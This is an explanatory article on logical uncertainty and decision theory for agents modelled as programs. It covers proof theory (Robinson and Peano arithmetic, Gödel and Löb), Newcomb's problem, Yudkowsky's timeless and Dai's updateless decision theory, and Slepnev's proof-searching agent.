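# Logical uncertainty and the determined output of an agent's decision procedure

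## What a program returns, what can be proved and what an agent knows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that definitions and rules of inference settle without observation, such as what a given computer program returns or the value of a far-off digit of pi. A person who is unsure about tomorrow's weather lacks observations, whereas a person who is unsure about a long multiplication has all the information that determines the answer but has not done the calculation. Philosophers of probability were writing about this kind of uncertainty by 1950, and from 2009 on it became a practical problem for a group of decision theorists who model agents as programs. If an agent chooses its action by running a deterministic program (its decision procedure), then its decision is itself a logical fact. The agent can be uncertain about that fact, or hold contradictory beliefs about it, until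 it acts.

Suppose a program returns the last digit of 7 to the power 103. It starts from 1 and repeatedly multiplies by 7, keeping only the last digit each time, until it has done 103 multiplications. The digits cycle through 7, 9, 3 and 1. The first 100 multiplications complete 25 cycles, and the remaining three end on 3, so the program returns 3.

The program returns 3 whatever the people reading its code believe about the answer. One reader has not worked it out and has little confidence in any digit. Another has worked it out twice and believes both results. He got 3 by counting through the cycle, and 7 from a half-remembered rule that odd powers of 7 end in 7, which is true of the first and fifth powers but not the third.

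People often use "the answer" to mean three different things. The first is the program's determined output, the value it returns, which its code and input fix completely. The second is what a given set of axioms can prove about the program. The third is what a particular reasoner has derived so far, which depends on how long she has worked and how many mistakes she has made. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Their description is in an abstract reprinted in *New report* (2015), on logical uncertainty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They add that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this sort.

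### Theories, proofs and contradictions

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to recognise the axioms and check the steps. This matters for agents because it lets a computer list all the proofs of a theory one after another and search for a proof of a particular statement.

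Nearly everything here needs only two theories of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has eight axioms in the version Heck (2022) gives in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*. Two of them are that 0 is not the successor of any number (the successor of a number is that number plus one) and that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. Q is weak. It proves every instance of the rule that the order of addition makes no difference, but not the general rule. Nor does it prove that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this by adding one object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers and stipulating that Caesar is his own successor; with suitable sums and products for Caesar, all eight axioms still hold. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of mathematical induction (what holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of all numbers)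 and proves both general statements that Q cannot.

A theory is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation, and consistent otherwise. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property, which Heck illustrates by adding to Q the axiom that some number is its own successor. The resulting theory is unsound because the new axiom is false of the natural numbers. It is still consistent, because all its axioms are true in a structure that contains the natural numbers and Caesar, with Caesar as his own successor.

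Inconsistency is much worse than a false axiom, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this rule explosion. For example, a theory that contains both "the program returns 3" and "the program does not return 3" also implies "2 + 2 = 5".

1. The program returns 3. (One half of the contradiction.)
2. The program returns 3, or 2 + 2 = 5. (From line 1, since an "or" statement is true when either side is.)
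3. 2 + 2 = 5. (From line 2 and the other half of the contradiction, which strikes out the first alternative.)

The derivation works whatever the chosen statement is about. The man who believes both "3" and "7" has contradictory beliefs once he also grants that the program returns only one value. If he believed everything that follows from them in classical logic, he would also believe that the program returns 9 and that it returns nothing. People do not reason like that, and some logicians have built "paraconsistent" logics that block the derivation, so that a theory can contain a contradiction without proving everything. The agents in this literature mostly reason classically, so an undetected contradiction would allow them to prove any conclusion.

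### Every halting program has a provable output

If a program halts, even Q proves what it returns, because the steps of the run already supply most of the proof. The program for the last digit of 7 to the power 103 goes through 103 small steps, such as "9 times 7 is 63, keep the 3". Each step is a true statement about particular numbers. Q proves all true statements of that simple kind, and chaining them together gives a proof of the output.

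The general version is a theorem, stated by Heck, that Q proves every true Σ<sub>1</sub> statement. A Σ<sub>1</sub> statement asserts that some number has a property that a finite check can confirm. "This program halts and returns 3" has that form, because a finite run can be coded as a single number, and a finite check can confirm that the number codes such a run. Also, for each input on which a computable function has a value, some formula lets Q prove that the function has this value and no other.

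A consistent theory that includes Q therefore cannot prove that a halting program returns anything other than its actual output. For example, such a theory proves that the program computing the last digit of 7 to the power 103 returns 3 and nothing else, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that the program returns 7. Even the unsound theory in which some number is its own successor proves the correct output for this program and every other halting program.

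If an agent's program halts, a proof of its output exists. The common statement that such an agent "cannot prove its own output" therefore means that the agent does not find a proof before it acts. It acts at the latest when it reaches its proof limit, which is the length of proof or amount of computing time at which it stops searching.

How much the limit matters depends on the method of proof. In the standard notation of Q, the numeral for a number is a 0 preceded by that many successor symbols, so a proof that spelled out 7 to the power 103 in full would need around 10<sup>87</sup> symbols, more than anyone could write down. The program above keeps only one digit at a time, so a proof that follows its run has a manageable length. The argument from the cycle of four is shorter still, since it skips 100 of the 103 multiplications. All of these proofs establish the same fact, but a reasoner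 with a tight limit might have room for only the last.

When an agent searches for proofs about its own action, the search is part of its run. A proof that copies out the whole run must therefore be longer than the search it describes, so the agent cannot finish reading it before it acts. To learn its own output in advance, the agent needs a shortcut for its decision procedure, like the cycle of four for powers of 7, and sometimes one exists.

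### Programs that never halt

A consistent theory can be wrong about a program that runs for ever. Suppose a program goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts when it finds one equal to its own successor. It never halts. PA proves this easily by induction, but Q cannot prove it, for the reason Heck's example with Caesar shows. Q plus the false axiom is consistent, yet it proves that the search succeeds. This could not happen with a program that halts, because its finite run would refute any false claim about its output, whereas no finite run can refute the false claim that a program will eventually stop.

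Moving to a stronger theory, as from Q to PA, never solves this problem completely. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, announced in 1930, shows that any consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, including truths of the form "this search never succeeds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a concrete version using equations with whole-number coefficients, where the solutions must also be whole numbers. For any theory that proves no false Σ<sub>1</sub> statements, some of these equations have no solution, but the theory cannot prove this. A program that tries every combination of whole numbers in such an equation will run forever, and the theory cannot prove that it will.

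Alan Turing's 1936 work leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose some sound theory could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. Then we could test mechanically whether any program halts by running it while searching the theory for a proof that it never halts. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Turing showed that no mechanical test for halting works for all programs, so no such theory exists.

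This limit applies to each theory separately, so it doesn't make any truth unprovable in an absolute sense. According to the encyclopedia, one can always take an unprovable statement as a new axiom and so obtain a theory that proves it. The limit also matters less for decisions than one might suppose, because an agent that acts has halted. The possibility of never halting matters for agents that search for proofs without a limit and for agents that reason about other programs.

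### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent theory that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves everything, so any theory with that much arithmetic that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. A different theory may still be able to prove that the first is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond what PA can prove.

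Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is less well known but is used more in the theory of agents. It states that a theory proves the conditional "if this theory proves P, then P is true" only when it also proves P itself. This is surprising because one would expect a sound theory to prove every such conditional, since together they mean only that its proofs are reliable. The theorem also provides a strange way to prove P, because it is enough to prove within the theory that if P is provable there, then P is true.

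The restriction applies even to the example of the last digit. PA proves that the program returns 3 and that it does not return 7. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that there is no PA proof of "the program returns 7". Because PA refutes that statement, a PA proof of it would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A reasoner who relies on PA alone can thus establish what a program returns but cannot establish that she will never find a proof that it returns something else.

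The distinction between what a program returns and what can be proved about it matters when the program is the reasoner's own decision procedure and what she proves about it affects what it returns. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to Löb's theorem appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says the institute's papers cite the theorem so often because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

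### Map, territory and the perfect logician

Writers in this field often call an agent's beliefs the map and whatever those beliefs are about the territory, an image that Alfred Korzybski popularized in the 1930s. A map can leave out a river, or show it in two places because two surveyors disagreed, without changing where the river runs. Similarly, of the two people with the code, the woman has a map with a blank where the last digit should be and the man has a map with two digits in that spot, while the program returns 3. Whether a fact of arithmetic belongs to the territory in the same full sense as a river is disputed, but one can use the image to distinguish beliefs from outputs without settling that question.

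Ordinary probability theory represents uncertainty about what the world is like, but not about what follows logically from what one already believes. It spreads a total weight of 1 over the ways the world might be, and the probability of a statement is the combined weight of the ways in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so it has probability 1. Suppose a program's code and the axioms of arithmetic imply that it returns 3. Anyone who is certain of the code and the axioms must then give probability 1 to "this program returns 3" and probability 0 to "this program returns 7", even before doing the calculation. The theory therefore assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

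The everyday use of probability theory assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that has published much of this work, traces the assumption to the step of judging how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. That step requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, cites I. J. Good (1950) and Clark Glymour (1980) for the general result that coherence and Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) together require logical omniscience.

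The standard defence of coherence is that anyone whose probabilities are incoherent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she is bound to lose. This only makes the demand for coherence look stranger. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party does not know. If the woman with the code sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the program returns 3, which it does, she is certain to lose 50 cents to someone who has observed nothing that she has not.

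The principle of explosion, that a logical falsehood implies anything, also causes trouble. In an example from LessWrong, someone betting on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) gives each possibility, odd or even, a probability of one half. One of the two is logically false, so it implies that she will win a billion dollars. Since she gives it a probability of one half, her bet is worth at least 500 million dollars. This absurd argument fails because she would have to know which possibility is false to derive the billion from it, and if she knew that, she would no longer give it a probability of one half. How to assign sensible probabilities before doing the computation is a problem with a long history.

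*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical matter, but for any given deterministic game he knows exactly which button presses produce which pictures. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner like him. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect, and smaller than it, so she cannot hold all of it in her head. Her own choice is also a fact about that world. Demski and Garrabrant remark that, since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action better than the rest.

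### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem connects these topics and is older than any of the work on programs. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

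| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that they are already filled, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they contain. The argument for taking one is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people who take one box to do better on average. If its forecasts are right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, those who take one box average *p* × 1,000,000 dollars and those who take both average 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 dollars. The first average is larger when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

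Philosophers have argued over the two cases ever since, usually without saying how the predictor forecasts the choice. If the agent is a deterministic program, the predictor can simply run a copy of its code. The forecast and the choice are then the same determined output, computed twice, so the top right and bottom left cells of the table, where they differ, cannot occur. In the same way, the last digit of 7 to the power 103 cannot be 3 on one machine and 7 on another. One of the two remaining cells is also impossible, but an agent that has not finished deciding does not yet know which.

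## The decision as the output of a fixed computation (2009)

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, proposed timeless decision theory, a general theory of choice built on the fact that an agent and a predictor running its code compute the same output. Robin Hanson's *What Program Are You?* (2009) quotes Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary, which is to choose as if one controlled "the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The choice then also settles what any other copies or simulations of that computation return. The agent thus treats its own decision as a logical fact that it has not worked out yet.

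Philosophers already had two main theories of choice. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news would be if the agent learned it had taken them, so it recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about, so it recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky kept the causal approach, but his agent imagines a different output of its decision procedure instead of a different physical act.

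### Two calculators and a missing cause

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These graphs have a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An operation called surgery calculates what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. It deletes the arrows into the variable's node, sets the node to the new value and recalculates everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged.

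Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and a higher risk of cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Anyone who sees a stranger smoke should think it more likely that he has the gene and will get cancer. If a woman deciding whether to smoke performs surgery on her own act in the causal graph, she deletes the arrow from the gene to the act. Her estimate of her risk is then the same whichever act she considers, so she smokes if she enjoys it. Yudkowsky accepts this recommendation but notices an error in the calculation, because smokers do not have the average risk. In Newcomb's problem the same error costs the agent money. The agent cuts its act off from its own source code, which the predictor has read, so it expects the opaque box to be full with the same probability whatever it does.

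His remedy starts from a puzzle about calculators. If two envelopes contain copies of the same letter, and one is sent to Mars and the other to Venus, someone who has not read the letter can learn what is in the Mars envelope by opening the one on Venus. If she read the letter before it was copied, she learns nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. This follows a general rule for causal graphs. If neither of two variables causes the other, and an observer knows all their common causes and none of their common effects, learning one should not change her estimate of the other.

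Two calculators, one sent to Venus and one to Mars, now replace the envelopes, and both are set to compute 123 × 456. An engineer can inspect every transistor before launch, so she knows all the physical common causes. If she hasn't done the multiplication, she doesn't know what either screen will show. But once she sees 56,088 on the Venus calculator, she is sure that the one on Mars shows the same number, and this inference breaks the rule. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph must contain another common cause that she has not observed, and that this can only be the result of 123 × 456.

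Like the engineer, an agent that has read its own source code and the predictor's knows the physical common causes of its act and the forecast. It does not know its decision, however, and if it learned either the act or the forecast, it could infer the other. The graph must therefore have a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to the act and the forecast. Yudkowsky made this argument in reply to the criticism that he had merely postulated the answer he wanted in Newcomb's problem, and he invited readers to produce a different graph that fits the same facts.

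The argument shows that someone who reasons with causal graphs and has not done the multiplication needs a node for its result. It gives no reason to think that a product of two numbers causes anything in the way a factory does. A perfect logician would not need the node, because she would know before launch what both screens would show. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky calls the result a "Platonic" output but adds that he is not claiming that computations exist in some Platonic realm.

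### The formula, and how it works in Newcomb's problem

The agent chooses its action by this rule, which Yudkowsky gives in nearly the same notation:

argmax<sub>A</sub> Σ<sub>O</sub> Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

- A stands for an available action, O for a possible outcome, and Utility(O) for a number that measures how much the agent wants O. "Argmax" picks the action for which the sum is greatest.
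- The symbol □→ means "if it were so, then it would be so". The agent sets the node on its left by surgery and reads off the probability of the outcome on its right.
- "Rest of universe" is what the agent knows apart from its output, including the starting state of its own computation.
- "This computation" is the formula itself, which refers to itself by the technique that Gödel used to construct statements about their own provability.

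The self-reference looks circular, since the agent seems to need the formula's output to evaluate the formula. Surgery avoids this because the agent sets the output to each action in turn during the evaluation instead of looking it up. Yudkowsky suggests this may be why an agent has to reason about counterfactuals when making a decision.

In Newcomb's problem, let utility be measured in dollars and let the predictor run a copy of the agent's code.

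1. The agent sets the output to "opaque box alone". The forecast and the act are both downstream, so both change to match. The predictor fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
2. The agent sets the output to "both boxes". The forecast changes to match, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.
3. The first sum is larger, so the formula's output is "opaque box alone".

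A causal decision theorist varies the physical act while holding the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. The timeless agent's comparison also works when the predictor is fallible. The expected payoffs it calculates for taking one box and for taking both then equal the average winnings of the players who make each choice, so it takes the opaque box alone even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

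The agent's determined output was "opaque box alone" all along, so the supposition in line 2 was a counterpossible, false in the same way as the claim that the program for the last digit returns 7. The agent could still reason about the supposition because it did not yet know that the supposition was false. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes the deliberating agent as imagining worlds that it does not know to be impossible.

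The agent may already know some of the things that depend on its output, and the formula requires it to recalculate those too. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is the standard example. A driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 on arrival. Once he is in the city, he gains nothing for himself by paying. A traveller who follows evidential or causal decision theory would therefore keep the money, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. A timeless agent in the city pays even though it already knows it is safe, because it reasons that the driver would have left it behind if its output had been "refuse".

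A timeless agent holds fixed everything causally upstream of its output. If it has a taste for cigarettes, it counts that taste as part of its starting state and has already drawn whatever conclusion the taste supports about its genes, so choosing to smoke gives it no further bad news about them.

This approach assumes that the causal graph is already available. Yudkowsky says that finding the causal structure of the world is in general as hard as building a full artificial intelligence, and that networks with logical uncertainty go well beyond those that known algorithms could learn. The 2010 paper also defers the formal algorithm. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky calls the theory "a solution-fragment" and says he would be coding the complete decision process if he had it.

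### Wei Dai's updateless version

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai used ideas then under discussion on LessWrong to assemble an alternative to Yudkowsky's theory, which Yudkowsky had discussed there but not yet published. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. It can't settle the choice by running S, because the problem is to decide what S should be. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string Z.

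Most directly, every program that calls S with input X receives Y. Other programs instead call a different routine that is logically tied to S. That routine might always return the same output as S, return only the first bit of it, or match S on some inputs but not others. So the output of S also determines, wholly or partly, what these programs do. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S as one of its parts. Newcomb's problem is then a program that calls S twice with the same input, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the agent chooses.

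Dai's agent starts with a list of programs it cares about, P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. When it receives X, it estimates how the programs would probably run if S returned each possible output Y, and returns the Y with the greatest expected utility. The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He does not say how it works, because handling logical uncertainty was an open problem. He describes even the use of expected utility here as a placeholder. A year later other writers replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs.

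His main example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that sees heads and then discards the tails case has no reason to pay. Dai's agent still cares about both runs of the program, with a weight of one half each, and its response to heads affects both. If the forecast is always right, paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Paying can be worthwhile even if the forecast is very poor. It costs $100 after heads and can bring in $10,000 after tails, so it only has to raise the probability of a "would pay" forecast by more than one percentage point.

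People came to call this updateless decision theory because the agent never deletes a program from its list because of what it observes. The agent can still learn in the ordinary way when that helps. In another of Dai's examples, it predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and the output that scores best on average is the proportion of red balls among those left.

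Yudkowsky found the proposal even stranger than his own. On his reading, the agent gives weight to copies of itself in universes it would ordinarily consider logically inconsistent, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3 instead of 1. A timeless agent supposes impossible things only about its own output, and only while it does not know that output.

### Which program does an agent control?

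Both theories assume that an agent can tell which computation it is. Hanson, an economist, denied this, arguing that no physical object corresponds to a unique program. The same object can be described as a program running on data in a vast number of ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, and the data is the arrangement of an object's particles. At the other, each distinct physical state is its own program and has no data. Someone who takes the laws of physics as her program would choose as though she controlled every object in the universe. If she takes her exact physical state as her program, she would choose as though she controlled only herself, so she would have no reason to connect her choice with a predictor's simulation of her and would take both boxes.

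Yudkowsky replied that "this computation" in his formula refers to the formula itself, not to the agent's whole brain. The formula's output is "a single canonical mathematical fact" that the agent is uncertain about. The agent supposes that the output is a certain action and infers what else would be true, much as mathematicians reason from one logical fact to another. It never has to decide which other computations count as "the same" as its own.

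He illustrated this with a pocket calculator. Someone who knows the circuit diagram types in "3 + 3" and sees "6". She can take the display to mean that 3 + 3 = 6, that a circuit of this design produces a certain pattern of lights, or only that 3 + 3 is even. Her interpretation may affect how much she can infer about a second, similar calculator. She can infer from the first interpretation that it will also show 6 for the same sum, and from the third only that it will show an even number. But her reasoning is unsound if she infers from one interpretation that the second calculator will show 6 and from another that it will show 7.

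This part of the reply works because a correct calculator's readings are all true, and sound reasoning from truths cannot lead to a contradiction. The calculator can therefore run many computations at once without causing a problem, and Hanson's observation that objects have many descriptions does not by itself produce conflicting advice. Yudkowsky also addressed the extreme case in which an agent seems to control physics. He argued that supposing a certain output would tell the agent something about physical law only if the agent already knew that the laws ruled out one of its options. It would then know that this option was not its output, and would have stopped considering it.

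The reply is weaker for agents that do not compute the formula exactly. Yudkowsky assumed enough computing power to do so, which hardly any agent outside a thought experiment would have. An agent that can only approximate the formula may produce a different output, and he conceded that he did not know whether the agent should then reason about its approximation or about the original. For a human being or an ordinary computer, "the" canonical fact may therefore be the output of a calculation that nobody is running, and Hanson's question arises again, now about which approximation the agent should identify with.

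Yudkowsky asked for a specific case where it matters which computation an agent takes itself to be, if the agent can make general mathematical inferences. Wei Dai offered the Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who are similar but not identical. Each player in this game does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. When the players run the same program on the same data, their outputs must match, so each should cooperate, a result that Yudkowsky lists among the merits of his theory. When the programs differ slightly, each player has to judge how much the other's output depends on her own.

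The outcome can depend on this judgement. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates, supposing that this player cooperates, and *b* the same probability supposing that she defects. The formula does not supply either number. Cooperating is worth 2*a* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*b*, so she should cooperate only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half.

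Yudkowsky answered that the problem also arises outside decisions. A bystander who knows something about the two programs and learns what one of them returned must also work out what this implies about the other. He assigned this task to a "magical logical inference module", the counterpart of Dai's subroutine. Dai agreed that a general theory of logical uncertainty would make it unnecessary to answer Hanson. The exchange replaced a question about identity with one about inference. This was some progress, since Hanson's question seemed to have no answer even in principle, but the theory still does not yield a definite recommendation in Dai's case.

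Hanson objected that the division into program and data rarely seemed obvious to him, and that a theory of how agents ought to act would need a theory of how they ought to identify themselves. Dai suggested that an agent could take the division as given, as it takes its utility function and initial probabilities. Other participants pointed out that the designers of an artificial agent will already have divided it into program and data. They also pointed out that causal decision theory has a similar gap, since it does not explain why a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma shouldn't regard herself as both players and choose among four pairs of moves.

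### Observing an output and supposing one

The comparison with calculators fails in one respect, which Yudkowsky says he noticed only after reading the computer scientist Gary Drescher. If an agent sees a procedure exactly like its own return action A2, it can infer that A2 scored higher than A1, because the procedure returns whichever action has the greatest expected utility. If the agent is still deliberating and asks what would happen if its own output were A2, it should conclude that its copies would return A2 too, but not that A2 scores higher, because it is still trying to find out which action does.

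Drescher's example, which Yudkowsky quotes, has a list of numbered actions, each worth its number. The agent considers A7 and values it at 7. It then considers A6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose A6. I know I'm a utility-maximizing agent." It already knows that another choice is worth 7, so if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7. But A6 is worth 6, so the agent has contradicted itself without making a logical error. The contradiction arises because the supposition that it chooses A6 is false. In the calculator argument, agreement between the different readings depended on the display being correct, and nothing guarantees that they agree when the agent starts from an output that the procedure does not return. By the principle of explosion, an agent that reasons classically from such a supposition could eventually derive anything.

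Mathematicians reason from suppositions that might be impossible. For some years they knew that the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves, implied Fermat's Last Theorem, though nobody had yet proved either. They valued this implication highly, but not "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true", which is equally valid in classical logic. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people have some workable way of handling such suppositions. He used the word "magic" for the missing part of the explanation, as a reminder that he did not understand it.

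Yudkowsky proposed two repairs for Drescher's case. The first separates physical conclusions from logical ones. An agent that supposes its output is A2 may infer that other physical mechanisms will output A2, but it may not infer anything within its own reasoning about how A2 compares with A1. The second puts logical facts in an order like that of causes. "A2 scores higher than A1" then comes before "the output is A2", so surgery on the output doesn't change the comparison of scores. In his reply to Drescher some weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had said this kind of surgery was why his theory avoids the mistake. By the time of the exchange with Hanson, he called the matter "much more unsolved" than the difficulties he could leave to ordinary logical reasoning.

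That was the more accurate assessment, because logic does not supply the order that the second repair needs. Given the agent's code, "A2 scores higher" and "the output is A2" each imply the other, so neither comes first. The choice of order can also change the decision. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might reproduce the agent's calculation up to the comparison of scores and base its forecast on that. If the graph shows the forecast as an effect of the comparison, surgery on the output does not change the forecast, and the agent takes both boxes. If the graph shows the forecast as an effect of the output, the agent takes only one. The first repair has a similar problem, because it is unclear whether the predictor's forecast counts as a physical or a logical conclusion.

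In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Drescher agreed that timeless decision theory does not make the mistake about A6 and A7. He had meant the example to show that anyone who reasons about what would happen "if" must specify what to hold fixed, and that the meaning of "if" depends on what they specify. He suggested metacircular decision theory, in which the agent also chooses what to hold fixed. The agent would pick the set of facts to ignore that led to the best results, then apply the same test to that choice, and so on until the answer stopped changing.

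Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on the theory the agent starts with. A causal decision theorist who runs this test at 7 a.m. has no reason to care about predictors that scanned its code before then, since nothing it does now can affect what they saw. It would decide to take one box if the predictor scans it after 7 a.m. and both boxes otherwise, and repeating the test would not change that policy. Drescher agreed that he had specified the proposal hastily and too simply.

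## Agents that choose by searching for proofs (2010)

Yudkowsky's and Dai's theories don't specify how the agent works out what would follow from each of its possible outputs. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gives a method for simple problems, in which the agent searches for proofs. Slepnev credits the ideas behind it to Yudkowsky, Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussions. His agent knows its own code and the code of its world, and it compares several actions even though it can return only one.

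### The algorithm

The model has two programs, world() and agent(). world() represents the agent's whole situation and returns a number, the payoff. It calls agent() at one or more points, and agent() returns a number that stands for an action. Neither program takes input, so the code of each alone determines its output. The agent has the code of both programs and tries to make the payoff as large as possible. The same agent() has to work for many worlds, so its programmer can't write in the right answer.

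Suppose that the available actions are 1 and 2 and that the agent reasons in PA. It then chooses as follows (the double equals sign is programmers' notation for "is equal to"):

1. Go through every PA proof up to a fixed maximum length, which is the proof limit.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", with definite numbers for A and U, record the pair.
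3. At the limit, find the pair with the largest U and return its A.
4. If there are no pairs, return a default action.

Step 4 is there because, as a reader of the post noticed, the search might find nothing.

The search always ends because there are finitely many proofs up to a given length. The agent also never runs world(). If it did, world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever.

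Slepnev notes that one could write this program in any ordinary programming language, but it would take too long to finish. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10<sup>130</sup> strings of 100 symbols, and the agent has to find the proofs among them. In the discussion under the post, he calls the method completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent that knows all of its own code can still consider what would happen if it acted differently.

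Newcomb's problem takes four lines of Python. Output 1 means taking the opaque box alone, and output 2 means taking both.

```
def world():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (transparent if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The third line is the predictor, which calls agent() to make its forecast and fills the opaque box accordingly. The last line calls agent() again for the choice itself and adds up the money. The search runs like this:

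1. Suppose agent()==1. The test "agent() == 2" fails in the third line, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000. It fails in the last line too, so the transparent box adds nothing. The agent has proved "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000".
2. Suppose agent()==2. The test now succeeds both times, so the opaque box is empty and the transparent box adds 1,000. The agent has proved "agent()==2 implies world()==1000".
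3. The search continues to the limit without finding a higher payoff for either action.
4. The largest payoff is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1.

When world() runs, both calls return 1 and the payoff is 1,000,000. The proofs in lines 1 and 2 use only the fact that both calls return the same value, which must be true because the program they call is deterministic and takes no input. The proofs don't use the agent's code.

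### Why a false premise does no harm

Line 3 needs a justification. The agent returns 1, so "agent()==2" is false, and in classical logic an "implies" statement with a false first half is always true. So "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" are both true. If the agent found a proof of the second statement, it would take both boxes to get a billion dollars and receive a thousand.

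This is impossible if PA is consistent. Suppose the agent did find such a proof. A billion would be the largest payoff on its list, so it would return 2. PA proves the output of every halting program, so PA would prove "agent()==2" and hence "world()==1000000000". But world() would return 1,000, and PA would prove that too, so PA would be inconsistent.

The same reasoning shows that the agent always receives the payoff it expects from the action it takes. Returning A makes the first half of "agent()==A implies world()==U" true, so world() returns U if the theory is consistent. Slepnev calls the reason the algorithm works "very weird", since most of the agent's theorems have false premises, and the premise that matters becomes true because the agent acts on it.

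The agent therefore chooses well in Newcomb's problem if PA is consistent and the limit is large enough for the two short proofs. Its action yields the payoff it found for that action, which is at least as high as the payoff it found for the other. The guarantee also covers other worlds in which the payoff depends only on what agent() returns. It does not cover worlds that inspect the agent's code or measure how long it runs, because such a world could single out any particular agent and penalise it.

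A slightly longer argument shows that each untaken action appears to have a single, definite consequence. Suppose the agent proved two payoffs for taking both boxes:

1. agent()==2 implies world()==1000.
2. agent()==2 implies world()==2000.
3. So agent()==2 implies a contradiction, because world() returns only one value.
4. So agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000, by explosion.

Line 4 would again make the agent take both boxes and show PA to be inconsistent. This argument requires more room under the limit, because a single proof has to contain both original proofs and the extra lines. Near the limit they may not fit, so the agent could find a second payoff there without reaching line 4. By the earlier argument, that payoff could only be low, and it would do no harm because the agent compares the highest payoffs it has found.

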